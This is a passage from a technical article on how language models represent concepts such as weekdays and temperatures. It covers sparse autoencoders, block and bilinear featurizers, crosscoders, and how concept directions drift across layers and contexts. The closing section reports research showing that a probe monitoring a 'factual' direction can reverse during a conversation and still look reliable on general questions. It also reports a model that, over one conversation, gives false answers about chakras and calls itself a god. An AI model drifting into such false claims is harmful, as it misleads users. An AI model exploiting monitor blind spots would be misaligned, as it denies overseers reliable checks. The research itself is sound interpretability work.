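Step 3 ignores the signs because atoms that never fire together can belong to the same concept. In a shattered circle, the Monday and Thursday atoms exclude each other because a token that names Monday doesn't name Thursday. Atoms for unrelated rare concepts also seldom fire together, so the number of times two atoms coincide has to be compared with the number expected by chance. In a sample of a million tokens, two atoms that each fire on 1% of tokens should coincide about 100 times by chance, so if they never do, chance doesn't explain it. If each fires on only 100 tokens, the expected number is 0.01, so finding no coincidence isn't evidence that they exclude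 each other, and testing rare concepts takes far more data.

Atoms can also exclude each other without sharing a concept. For example, an atom that fires only at the word "the" never fires together with one that fires only at the word "Monday". A group from step 3 is a candidate that still needs the check in step 4 and a look at the texts.

Engels and colleagues clustered atoms by how similar their directions are, but this method misses many of these groups. Two atoms that together capture a circle can be at right angles, just as two unrelated atoms can. In a shattered circle, the atoms for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, which is enough to link them in a chain. But if the ring also bends through two more dimensions, with a second wave as strong as the first, that cosine falls to 0.20.

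Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, the three most relevant to each of colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom fires given that another does, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between the atoms' strengths did not recover the groups. The test was small, and the simpler measure did about as well as the Ising model, so the reasons for doing the extra work of fitting an Ising model are mostly theoretical.

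In an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B with about 64 active atoms per token, the procedure found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without being given those concepts in advance. It also found a previously undescribed curve representing the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues present such findings as a source of hypotheses. They call grouping after training a workaround, because many atoms respond to several things at once, which makes the couplings between atoms less clear.

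An outside test supports that caution. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built artificial data from 128 shapes and measured how well SAE atoms recovered each one. Single atoms reached an average R² of 0.36. Two methods of grouping atoms by their firing raised this to 0.60 and 0.65. When some concepts tended to occur together, as real ones do, the scores of these two methods fell to 0.41 and 0.59 because they merged atoms from different concepts. The researchers had also tried Ising couplings, among other methods, on SAEs for vision models, "without great success".

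### Which problems with SAEs this explains

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling accounts for several known weaknesses of SAEs. The evidence differs a good deal from one weakness to another.

The best supported explanation is that learned features are unstable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. We would expect this for a circle, because different pairs of atoms can span its plane. One training run might learn the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The two pairs span the same plane, but no atom from the first run has a cosine above 0.71 with any atom from the second. A row in a concept store that holds one atom may therefore have no counterpart after retraining.

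When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the atoms' directions matched poorly, but the SAEs' responses to activations from a single concept's shape matched closely. This fits the explanation, but some agreement is unavoidable because SAEs that reconstruct these activations well must preserve their shape. The SAEs also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the random initialization.

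Tiling also gives one reason for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad atom with several narrow ones. A curve has no natural number of pieces, so an SAE with more atoms can always divide it more finely. The Llama SAEs divided some parts of a curve more finely than necessary and covered other parts with several redundant atoms.

This explanation for weak steering is only a proposal. Adding an atom that represents one region of a curve may push the activation off the curve, much as a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle of days. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along several curves by moving between centroids and got gradual changes in the output, but they did not compare single atoms with groups of atoms. Bad labels are an alternative explanation, since Jørgensen and Hansen steered much better with SAE atoms once they used labelled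 data to choose them.

The explanation for misleading labels is also a proposal illustrated with examples. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another for extreme heat, which fire at opposite ends of one temperature curve. Each label is accurate for its region, but a table listing both would have two unconnected rows and no entry for temperature.

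### Blocks instead of atoms

Instead of grouping atoms after training, researchers can train a dictionary whose entries are already groups. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces each atom with a block of b directions. Each block has b coordinates instead of a single strength, and the length of the vector they form shows how strongly the concept is present. The network keeps the few blocks with the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. The coordinates in a kept block can take any values, including negative ones, so one block of two directions can represent a whole circle.

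Blocks also reduce the number of bits needed to describe an activation. If a dictionary has 1,000 blocks of three directions and uses four blocks at a time, identifying the active four takes about 35 bits. An SAE with the same 3,000 directions would need about 110 bits to identify the 12 it uses. Larger blocks leave less of the activation unexplained, but each active block then has more coordinates to record. For DINOv3, a vision model, the total description length was lowest with two to four directions per block. Even blocks of 16 directions used only about three of them on average.

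On artificial sums of shapes, the block networks recovered the parts with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an SAE. These data follow exactly the pattern the method assumes, so it was likely to do better than the SAE. Jerpelea and Ananthram got a lower score, 0.77, on their own artificial data, but the score didn't fall when concepts occurred together.

They also trained ten block networks that differed only in their random start. Straight segments, spheres, helices and tori each nearly always ended up in a single block. The other shapes sometimes split across two blocks, even when the concepts were independent and the number of blocks equalled the number of shapes. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for a concept raised the share of shapes recovered well from 77% to 90%. Some blocks were too large and held up to three unrelated straight-line features. When the researchers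 mixed blocks of one, two and three directions, training failed to match the blocks to the right concepts.

Most of the evidence from real networks concerns images. In DINOv3 and another vision model, Jerpelea and Ananthram found most features split among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that blocks represent quantities such as progress through a task better than SAE atoms do. No one has yet tested whether blocks would keep concepts such as calendars or temperatures from being split up in a large language model.

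### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, worked with language models from the start. They used a mixture of factor analysers, an older statistical method that divides activation space into regions. Each region has a centre and a few directions along which activations in that region vary:

x ≈ μ + Wz

Here μ is the centre, the columns of W are the region's ten directions, and z is the position along them. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one region covered film and book genres, and its directions separated fantasy from detective stories and television series.

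The researchers trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A concept could still be split across several regions. Happiness and surprise, for instance, were separate regions in a wider neighbourhood of emotions. Of 670 regions they examined, 61% had at least one region on the same theme among their three nearest neighbours. The distance between regions' centres can therefore help identify related regions, unlike the cosine between SAE atoms.

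Steering moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre. The median score was about twice that of SAE atoms in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. Prompting and a supervised steering method still did better. The centres also held information that the models use. In Gemma, swaps that changed an entity's continent, language or country worked as well with the centres alone as with the full method. But for a task that depended on an answer's position in a multiple-choice list, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the directions inside the regions.

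Shafran and colleagues report that interpretable parts made up, on average, 96% of a decomposition into regions and 29% of an SAE decomposition. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap is weaker support for the claim about misleading labels than it appears. For SAEs, a language model judged whether an atom's published description fitted the text. For positions inside a region, people judged whether the nearest examples shared a concept that the farthest ones lacked.

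The main weakness of regions is that an activation normally belongs to only one, even when it expresses several concepts. If each activation is the sum of a part for the day and a part for the temperature, seven days and ten temperatures take 17 points to cover separately but 70 to cover in every combination. Bhalla and colleagues prove that region centres covering such combinations can't also lie close to the individual shapes, at least when the shapes occupy subspaces at right angles to each other and the second stays away from the origin. In Fel and colleagues' artificial test, the mixture reached an R² of only 0.38. Adding up the contributions of several regions raised this to 0.88, although they consider this a practical fix without a proper model behind it.

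### Detecting a whole circle with squares

Bilinear autoencoders also learn groups during training, by a different route. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the usual reading, a dot product, with a weighted sum of squared dot products:

reading = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

If v₁ and v₂ lie along the two axes of the circle of days and both weights equal 1, Monday gives 1² + 0² = 1 and Tuesday gives 0.62² + 0.78² ≈ 1. Every day gives the same reading, so a single dictionary entry can detect "day of the week", and the two dot products before squaring show which day it is. Because of the squaring, x and −x also give the same reading, so the reading alone doesn't distinguish a concept from its opposite. The earlier *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) also notes this symmetry.

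Each entry combines directions from a shared pool, with the combination learned during training. In Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model, entries that combined several directions reconstructed the activations better than entries with one. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the multi-direction entries well. One entry placed "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separated "in" before a time from "in" before a place.

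The individual entries in these autoencoders were also unstable, even though the autoencoders learned groups during training. Among versions that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse readings, individual entries agreed by 15–50%, while the spaces that the full dictionaries covered agreed by more than 90% at similar settings. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. Until someone runs them, a bilinear entry is better evidence of where to look for a concept than of what the model uses.

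## Following a concept across layers and token positions

A block, an atom or a row in a concept store describes activations only at the layer it came from. Suppose the sea vector (0.6, 0.8) comes from layer 10, and layer 11 adds (−1.4, −0.2) whenever the text is about the sea. The sea's contribution to the activation is then (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the stored vector. Its projection onto the stored vector is therefore zero, even though the activation holds as much information about the sea as before.

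A vector can also fail because the model has copied the information to another token, or because several components each supply only part of the concept.

### How far directions turn

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured how much the directions for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, turn between layers in 29 models. It computed each direction at every layer as the difference between the mean last-token activations of two groups of texts. It then divided the layers into zones, each around a peak in how well the concept separated the two groups. The cosine similarity between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a zone averaged only 0.285. Noise in the estimates alone would have lowered it from 1 to about 0.97.

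Henry ignores the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal of direction would count as no change. He works independently and has withdrawn several claims from the paper's first version. His results are also little help in choosing the best layer. Vectors from just after a zone did better than vectors from its peak in 69% of cases, but they beat vectors from other layers of similar depth in only 53%, which is close to chance.

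A concept's direction can turn only partway at each layer and still end up nearly orthogonal to where it started. Suppose the directions in adjacent layers have a cosine similarity of 0.7. If each turn is towards a dimension orthogonal to all the earlier directions, the similarities multiply, so after eight layers the similarity to the original direction is 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06.

Some directions are much more stable. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what led to its answer. Three of the vectors for Gemma-3 12B had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, although they came from different prompts and from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. The vectors that did not align came from layers 1 to 7.

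SAE atoms also change most in the earliest layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that 83% of the atoms in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B had no close match in layer 1. The share fell to 52% from layer 1 to layer 2, and to below 5% in later layers. Layer 0 mostly encodes which token is present, before attention has brought in much context. But the study counted a cosine of 0.3 as a match, so an atom could be matched even if its direction had turned by about 73°.

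### Mapping where a vector works

To find out where a vector works, one can test it in four steps:

1. Using one set of contrasting texts, compute a vector at every layer and at each token that might matter, such as the name of the day and the last token.
2. Compute the cosine between each pair of vectors. As a baseline, split the texts in half and compare the two vectors from the same layer and token.
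3. Read and steer with each vector at the other layers, using new texts. Adjust the steering strength to the typical length of the activations, which grows from layer to layer.
4. Patch the whole activation from another run at each layer and token, and record how much the answer changes.

With 32 layers and five tokens, the first step gives 160 vectors, and testing each one at every combination of layer and token position would take 25,600 tests. Patching before the third step can rule out many of these combinations.

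A measurement that takes less compute may also help predict how well steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested steering on 24 concepts by computing a difference of means at each layer and adding it there. A score for how accessible a concept was to a linear readout predicted the largest steering effect, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Each concept had a single token as its target, so the score may work less well for concepts such as formality.

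The weekday circle in Mistral 7B shows why a vector is worth testing at other layers. Engels and colleagues took two planes from layer 8, one found through SAE atoms and one fitted to the weekday questions. At layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, with an average logit difference of −2.32 (lower is better), while the fitted plane gave 0.029.

If the model had kept its original answer, the score would normally be clearly positive. The intervention on the fitted plane also replaced the rest of the activation with an average, so a score near zero probably means that it erased the original day without putting a new one in its place.

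The fitted plane came from only 49 prompts, so it may have relied on patterns specific to layer 8. The SAE learned its atoms from over a billion tokens of varied text. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE found "more 'true' (or at least more robust) features". But this result covers one concept in one model, and SAE atoms can be unstable in other ways, so it does not establish that SAE vectors transfer better in general.

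### When the information moves to another token

When a model completes "Two days from Monday is", it predicts the answer at "is", so information about Monday has to reach that token. Attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information between tokens, copy it there.

To locate it, Engels and colleagues took 40 pairs of questions for each task that differed in either the starting day or month or the number to add. They replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at one token with its output from the other question, and measured how much of the change in answer this produced:

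share recovered = (patched score − original score) / (other question's score − original score)

The score is the logit of the other question's answer minus the logit of the original answer. If it is −3 in the original run, 5 in the other run and 1 after patching, the patch recovers 4 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 50%.

The results showed that MLPs process the day and the number at their own tokens, a few attention heads copy the information to the last token around layers 15 to 17, and MLPs at that token compute the answer.

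Mistral's activations at the day's own token still form a clear circle at layer 30, long after the model has copied the day to another token. A probe on these activations could identify the day almost perfectly, but changing the representation there would have little effect on the answer.

An attention head can also change a vector's direction when it copies it to another token, because it multiplies what it reads by a matrix before adding the result there. A head that swaps two coordinates would copy (1, 0) as (0, 1). The vectors for Monday at the token "Monday" and at the last token may therefore need separate rows, even within the same layer.

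Sometimes a concept appears only at one kind of token. When Gurnee and colleagues studied line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they unexpectedly found that the model represents the width of a line only at the tokens that end lines. A probe at ordinary words would have missed it. Ordinary SAEs don't directly show how information moves between tokens, because they encode each token separately. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes giving each feature its own timescale, so that the dictionary shows which information lasts across tokens.

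### How attention heads build the character count

No single component of Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break. Five attention heads in layer 0 do most of the early counting. Each attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually shifts to the most recent tokens.

Tokens average about four characters, so a head's attention pattern gives a rough estimate of the number of characters since the last line break. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens, which suggests a count of around 16. Once it stops attending to the break, the count must be higher. The head also corrects its estimate when the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

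Other heads make this shift at different distances from the break. Each head's output runs along a nearly straight line, but the outputs add up to a curve. Suppose three heads switch on one after another, and each adds a vector in its own direction:

| Count | Head A | Head B | Head C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 40 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
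| 70 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 100 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Head A's output is the same for counts of 40, 70 and 100, so that output alone can't distinguish them. The sum of the heads' outputs is a different point for every count, and the path through these points bends even though each head adds only a straight piece.

The five heads in layer 0 together predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. The heads in layer 1 make similar estimates, but they can also use and refine layer 0's representation of the count, which is already curved. The curve bends more sharply with each of the first few layers, so its shape changes as well as its direction.

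Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's count at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, keeping the two tokens' counts consistent. This changed where the model broke the line, even when they limited the change to six dimensions. Because later heads can read an unchanged count from another token, a store entry for such a concept may need to specify a set of coordinated changes.

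### Looking for one feature in many layers

Researchers can train a separate SAE at each layer and look for matching atoms afterwards, but two SAEs may divide the same concept differently. Several newer tools learn features across layers from the start.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, reads activations from several layers and produces one list of feature strengths:

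f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations at two layers, the E's are learned matrices, b is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each layer's activation from the same strengths, using a different matrix D for each layer:

a₁ ≈ D₁f + c₁,  a₂ ≈ D₂f + c₂,  …

A feature therefore has one strength for each token but a different vector at each layer. In the sea example, its vectors would be (0.6, 0.8) at layer 10 and (−0.8, 0.6) at layer 11.

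Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, but many had a substantial vector at most or all layers. Although a feature's vectors were more stable across layers than chance would predict, they changed a lot even where the feature stayed strong. The researchers show this in plots of randomly chosen features but don't report how many features persist, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

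They also trained a crosscoder to compare activations before an MLP with what the MLP adds. Many features appeared in both places, but each feature's two vectors were only weakly similar. The drift may therefore occur because an MLP passes on a feature but writes it in another direction.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one ordinary SAE on activations from every layer, so each feature has the same vector throughout the model. For a given token, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay active in later ones.

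For example, an atom might fire only at layer 4 for one token and only at layer 10 for another. The layer where it fires doesn't vary within either token, but across the two tokens it varies by 3 around an average of 7. Across 10 million tokens, variance in the layers where each individual atom fired made up 54–88% of the total variance in layers. For a single token, an atom's variance was about 1–10% of its variance across tokens.

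A concept's direction may change from layer to layer, and a fixed atom can't follow it. Lawson and colleagues tested whether this explains the pattern by using a learned linear map to translate each layer's activations into coordinates closer to those of the last layer. Atoms then spread over somewhat more layers for a single token, but over fewer when the researchers combined tokens. The SAE also keeps only the 32 strongest atoms at each layer, so an atom may drop out because others have become stronger.

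Cross-layer transcoders read the activation at one layer and predict what the MLPs in that layer and all later ones will add to the residual stream. A crosscoder instead models what the stream contains, including features that persist without any further contribution from an MLP. Because cross-layer transcoders predict only MLP outputs, they also leave out the copying between tokens that attention heads do. Lindsey and colleagues describe only preliminary experiments with them.

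| Tool | Same at every layer | Can differ between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Strength on a given token | Vector |
| Multi-layer SAE | Vector | Strength on a given token |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Strength, read at one layer | Vector added to each MLP's output |

Multi-layer SAEs and crosscoders can't give comparable counts of how many features persist across layers, because a crosscoder can treat a direction that turns from layer to layer as one feature, which a multi-layer SAE would split. But a crosscoder gives each feature only one strength per token, shared across all layers, so it can't show a feature being active at layer 4 for one token and layer 10 for another.

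Later studies use these tools mainly to investigate particular questions. Gurnee and colleagues found the model's representation of the character count with a crosscoder of 10 million features, each reading from one layer and writing to that layer and later ones. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) adapts crosscoders to follow features across snapshots of a model taken during training.

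### One concept or a chain of related ones

Matching features across layers may join different concepts that tend to occur together. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature after an MLP that responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs before the MLP were features that each responded to a particular word. If a text's only sign of uniqueness is the word "special", the narrow feature and the general one are active together, so a crosscoder might combine them.

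Matching atoms through their weights has the same problem. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that takes the dot product of an atom's vector in one layer with an atom's encoder weights in another. A high value means that the earlier atom would help activate the later one. We would expect this if both atoms represented the same concept, but also if the model used "special" to work out "unique".

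The low cosine similarity between Henry's early and late directions could also reflect either a rotation or a change of concept. He computed each layer's direction separately, so the directions are linked only by coming from the same pairs of texts. For example, an early direction for formality might detect long words, while a later one detects a formal tone.

Texts that express a concept without its usual words can help show whether an early-layer vector and a later-layer vector represent the same concept. For example, "there was no other like it" expresses uniqueness without using "special" or "exceptional". If the later vector responds to this phrase but the early one doesn't, the two should have separate names in a concept store. This test requires reading each layer's vector separately, because a crosscoder gives one strength for all layers, which would hide the difference. Even if both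 vectors respond, other texts might separate them, so agreement on a few examples is only weak evidence that they represent one concept.

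## Checking whether a vector still holds when the context changes

Even at a fixed layer and token position, the activation for a concept varies with the text before it. In a language model, the activations at "bank" in "the river bank" and "the savings bank" differ because the model has already processed "river" or "savings". Word2vec and GloVe, the first widely used word vectors, gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same vector for both meanings.

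*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between a word's activations in different sentences, using three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In all three, the similarity was lower in the upper layers, meaning that a word's activations varied more with context there. Words such as "the" and "of" varied the most, although they don't have separate senses in the way "bank" does, so the variation can't be explained only by words having several meanings.

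A raw cosine is misleading here because nearly all activations in these models point in similar directions. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, the activations of two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. If two uses of "bank" had a cosine of 0.95 in a layer where random words averaged 0.99, they would be less alike than two random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from each measurement.

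After this correction, the best single vector for a word explained less than 5% of the variation in its activations, on average. The correction subtracts the percentage explained for a random mixture of words. For example, if one vector explained 62% of the variation for "bank" and 58% for a random mixture, the corrected figure would be 4%.

This result looks bad for a table with one vector per concept, but it doesn't show what goes wrong when the context changes. There are at least three possibilities:

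| Effect of context | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared shift | Related concepts all move by the same amount, so the differences between them survive | Swap related words into the same text and subtract their average |
| Rearrangement | Concepts that were far apart become neighbours, or the reverse | Compare the distances between concepts before and after |
| Change of meaning | A high reading along a direction starts to indicate something else | Read examples with known labels at several points in the text |

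### Weekdays in ordinary web text

Gupta and colleagues tested for a shared shift by substituting weekdays in ordinary web text. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, and recorded the activation at the weekday in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used 16,879 of the excerpts to find the plane of the weekday ring and analysed the remaining 32,799.

In that plane, activations for the same day were scattered so widely that they overlapped with those for other days. Their typical distance from the day's average was 0.65 times the radius of the ring, while the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

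The researchers then ran each excerpt again with each of the other six days at the end. An excerpt about a statement that someone made on Thursday became one about a statement made on Monday, and so on. From each activation they subtracted the average of all seven:

corrected activation = activation for this day − average over the seven days in the same text

Suppose Monday is normally at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), and a news report adds (0.5, 0.4) to both. They are then at (1.5, 0.4) and (−0.40, 0.83), but the step from Monday to Thursday is still (−1.90, 0.43). Subtracting the average position of the days removes whatever the text adds to all of them.

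The correction reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. Some reduction was inevitable because each activation contributes to the average subtracted from it, but if the text had moved each day independently, the scatter would have fallen only to about 0.60. Context therefore mostly shifted all seven days together. Some texts also changed the size of the ring but hardly rotated it.

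This helps steering with differences, because adding the step from Monday to Thursday should have a similar meaning in a news report and in a list of opening hours. Reading the day from a single activation is harder, because the activation doesn't show how much of its position comes from the shift. If a text moved every day by (−1.90, 0.43), Monday would land where Thursday normally is.

Running the text once with each of the seven days solves this problem but takes seven times as much compute. Training a probe on varied text takes less, and the probe learns to use directions that the shift affects little. Gupta and colleagues decoded the day almost perfectly from the weekday token in held-out excerpts, so the information for such a probe is available. At later tokens, accuracy was mostly near chance and the ring shrank to about a tenth of its size, so the substitution test is best run at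 the weekday token.

The test also needs words that can replace each other. "Thursday" can replace "Monday" in nearly any sentence, but replacing "bank" with "river" often produces nonsense. The change in activation may then reflect the odd sentence as much as the difference between the concepts.

### How far a shift extends beyond close relatives

The weekdays are unusually alike, so a shift that applies to all of them might not apply to other words. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared about 1,000 varied words in 23 models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They put each word into a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five others that emphasised its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. They then subtracted the word's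 activation in the neutral template from its activation in each of the others to get its displacement.

The displacements varied in length and direction, whereas they would all have been the same if a template moved every word equally. No single direction accounted for the variation, since the first principal component explained only 7–15% of it.

However, the displacements did have a lot in common. The researchers measured the angle between each one and the average direction, and the mean squared angle was between 0.43 and 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38° to 50°. If the directions were spread evenly over a space with thousands of dimensions, the typical angle would be about 90°. The low percentages make sense only if PCA subtracted the average before looking for components, as it normally does. The results therefore describe a substantial common shift, plus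 individual differences that no single direction can summarise.

These differences are partly predictable. More concrete words deviated less from the average direction (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41), as did words that resemble many others in meaning (−0.22 to −0.32). The correlations are too weak to use for correcting an individual word's vector, but they suggest the variation is not just noise.

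Hu and colleagues tested whether words that a context moves in similar ways in one model also move similarly in another. They predicted a word's displacement in the second model as a weighted average of other words' displacements there. The weights came entirely from Qwen2.5-7B and were based on how similarly the words moved in that model. These predictions were better than ones with shuffled weights, so the patterns of similarity are partly shared between the models.

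One correction per context will therefore not work equally well for every row of a concept store. Subtracting a shared shift is safest within a family such as the weekdays, where someone has measured the shift. Hu and colleagues likewise see steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that leaves out meaningful variation. They tested only English words in short templates, so longer and more natural texts may produce larger differences.

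### When the prompt defines new neighbours

Context can also change which concepts are close together. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common, unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by repeatedly moving to a random neighbouring square. The prompt never described the grid, but the model could infer it from which words followed each other.

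The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens. With enough context, the averages formed a grid in the first two principal components at layer 26, with each word near its neighbours in the hidden grid. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected for two fruits, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, matching their arrangement in the prompt.

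To measure the change without relying on a plot, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum of the squared distances between words that are neighbours in the prompt's layout

A lower energy means the activations fit the layout better. But the energy can also fall because all the activations have moved closer together, so it helps to divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words.

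Suppose a prompt defines the ring apple–sand–orange–math, and the model starts with the two fruits together:

| | Apple | Sand | Orange | Math | Energy, neighbours | Energy, all pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| After | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The four points sit at the corners of the same square in both rows, but orange and math have swapped places. A table that stored only the overall shape would not record the swap.

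In the real experiment, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at choosing valid next words. Copying word pairs from the prompt could not explain how accuracy rose. Changing the activations along the top principal components affected the model's choices, though the researchers call this causal test preliminary.

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with the days of the week, linking days that are not neighbours in the calendar. This time, the first two components at layer 21 still showed the calendar ring, while the third and fourth showed the new one. The model still learned to follow the new links. Anyone who checked only the first two components would wrongly conclude that the context had changed nothing.

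A plot of later components needs a control. The weekday ring already bends into further dimensions, where a wave that repeats twice around the ring places days three apart next to each other. If a prompt linked such days, its ring would appear in those components before the model had learned anything from the prompt. Comparing the same components near the start and end of the prompt would show whether the ring was already there or the model learned it from the prompt.

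### When only the question changes

In the tests by Tiblias and colleagues, changing only the final question turned the circle of dates into clusters, so a rearrangement doesn't require hundreds of examples.

The question comes after the dates, so it can't alter the activations at the date tokens. It changes the activation at the end of the prompt, where the model combines the dates with the question. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model first places each date on a general shape and then transforms the shape to suit the task. A circle taken from the date tokens could therefore remain valid for every question, while a shape taken from the last token would be valid only for similar questions.

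### Whether the model can use the new layout

Models may not be able to make much use later of the new layouts they form from a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the grid experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models reliably continued the list of words with a valid word when the list was in their own reply, but often failed when the same list was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply.

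Only a few formatting tokens separated the list from the answer. The layouts were equally clear in both cases, if anything slightly clearer when the list was in the user's message. So the model formed the layout but failed to use it.

Lepori and colleagues then added a harder task. After the list, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it, and a new word to apply the rule to. The models answered at most about 40% of these questions correctly on a 4-by-4 grid with the simpler rules. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the low scores.

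In the examples of the rule, the words' activations also fitted the grid less well than in the list. The new layout apparently was specific to one stretch of text and weakened when the words appeared in another role. A rearrangement is therefore a reason to test a stored vector where someone will use it, but not to replace it with one from the new layout.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

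When the context changes, readings along a fixed direction can come to indicate the opposite of its label. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found this with a direction for factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026).

They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and added "Yes" in one run and "No" in another. They trained a linear probe to tell the factual answer from the false one, using the activation at the answer token. Then they put the same kinds of questions at the end of longer conversations and calculated a margin:

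margin = sum over questions of (reading for the factual answer − reading for the false answer)

The margin distinguishes a reversal from a shared shift. Suppose a probe gives the factual answer to a question a reading of 2 and the false answer a reading of −1, and readings above 0 count as factual. The margin is 3. If the conversation lowers both readings by 3, to −1 and −4, the probe classifies both answers as false, but the margin is still 3 and a lower threshold would classify them correctly. If the two readings swap instead, the margin is −3 and no threshold classifies both answers correctly.

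The researchers began with a short exchange in which the user says it is "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. The readings for unrelated science questions then reversed, as did a direction for ethical answers. Both effects also appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the factual one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples with the true labels. They tested this more robust direction on two conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

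General factual questions kept roughly the same readings throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the readings reversed. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracies show:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
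| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

A team that monitored the "factual" direction using only general questions would therefore think it still worked. The test has to include questions about the conversation's topic, where the readings reversed.

The chakras conversation is the clearer test because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. In the consciousness conversation, all the readings also shifted somewhat towards "false", so a shift and a reversal can happen together.

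### Beliefs or roles

These reversals might mean that the model changed what it represents as true. Alternatively, the direction may always have represented which answer fits the role the model is playing, and with no conversation that role is a truthful assistant. In that case, the direction's label in the concept store was wrong from the start.

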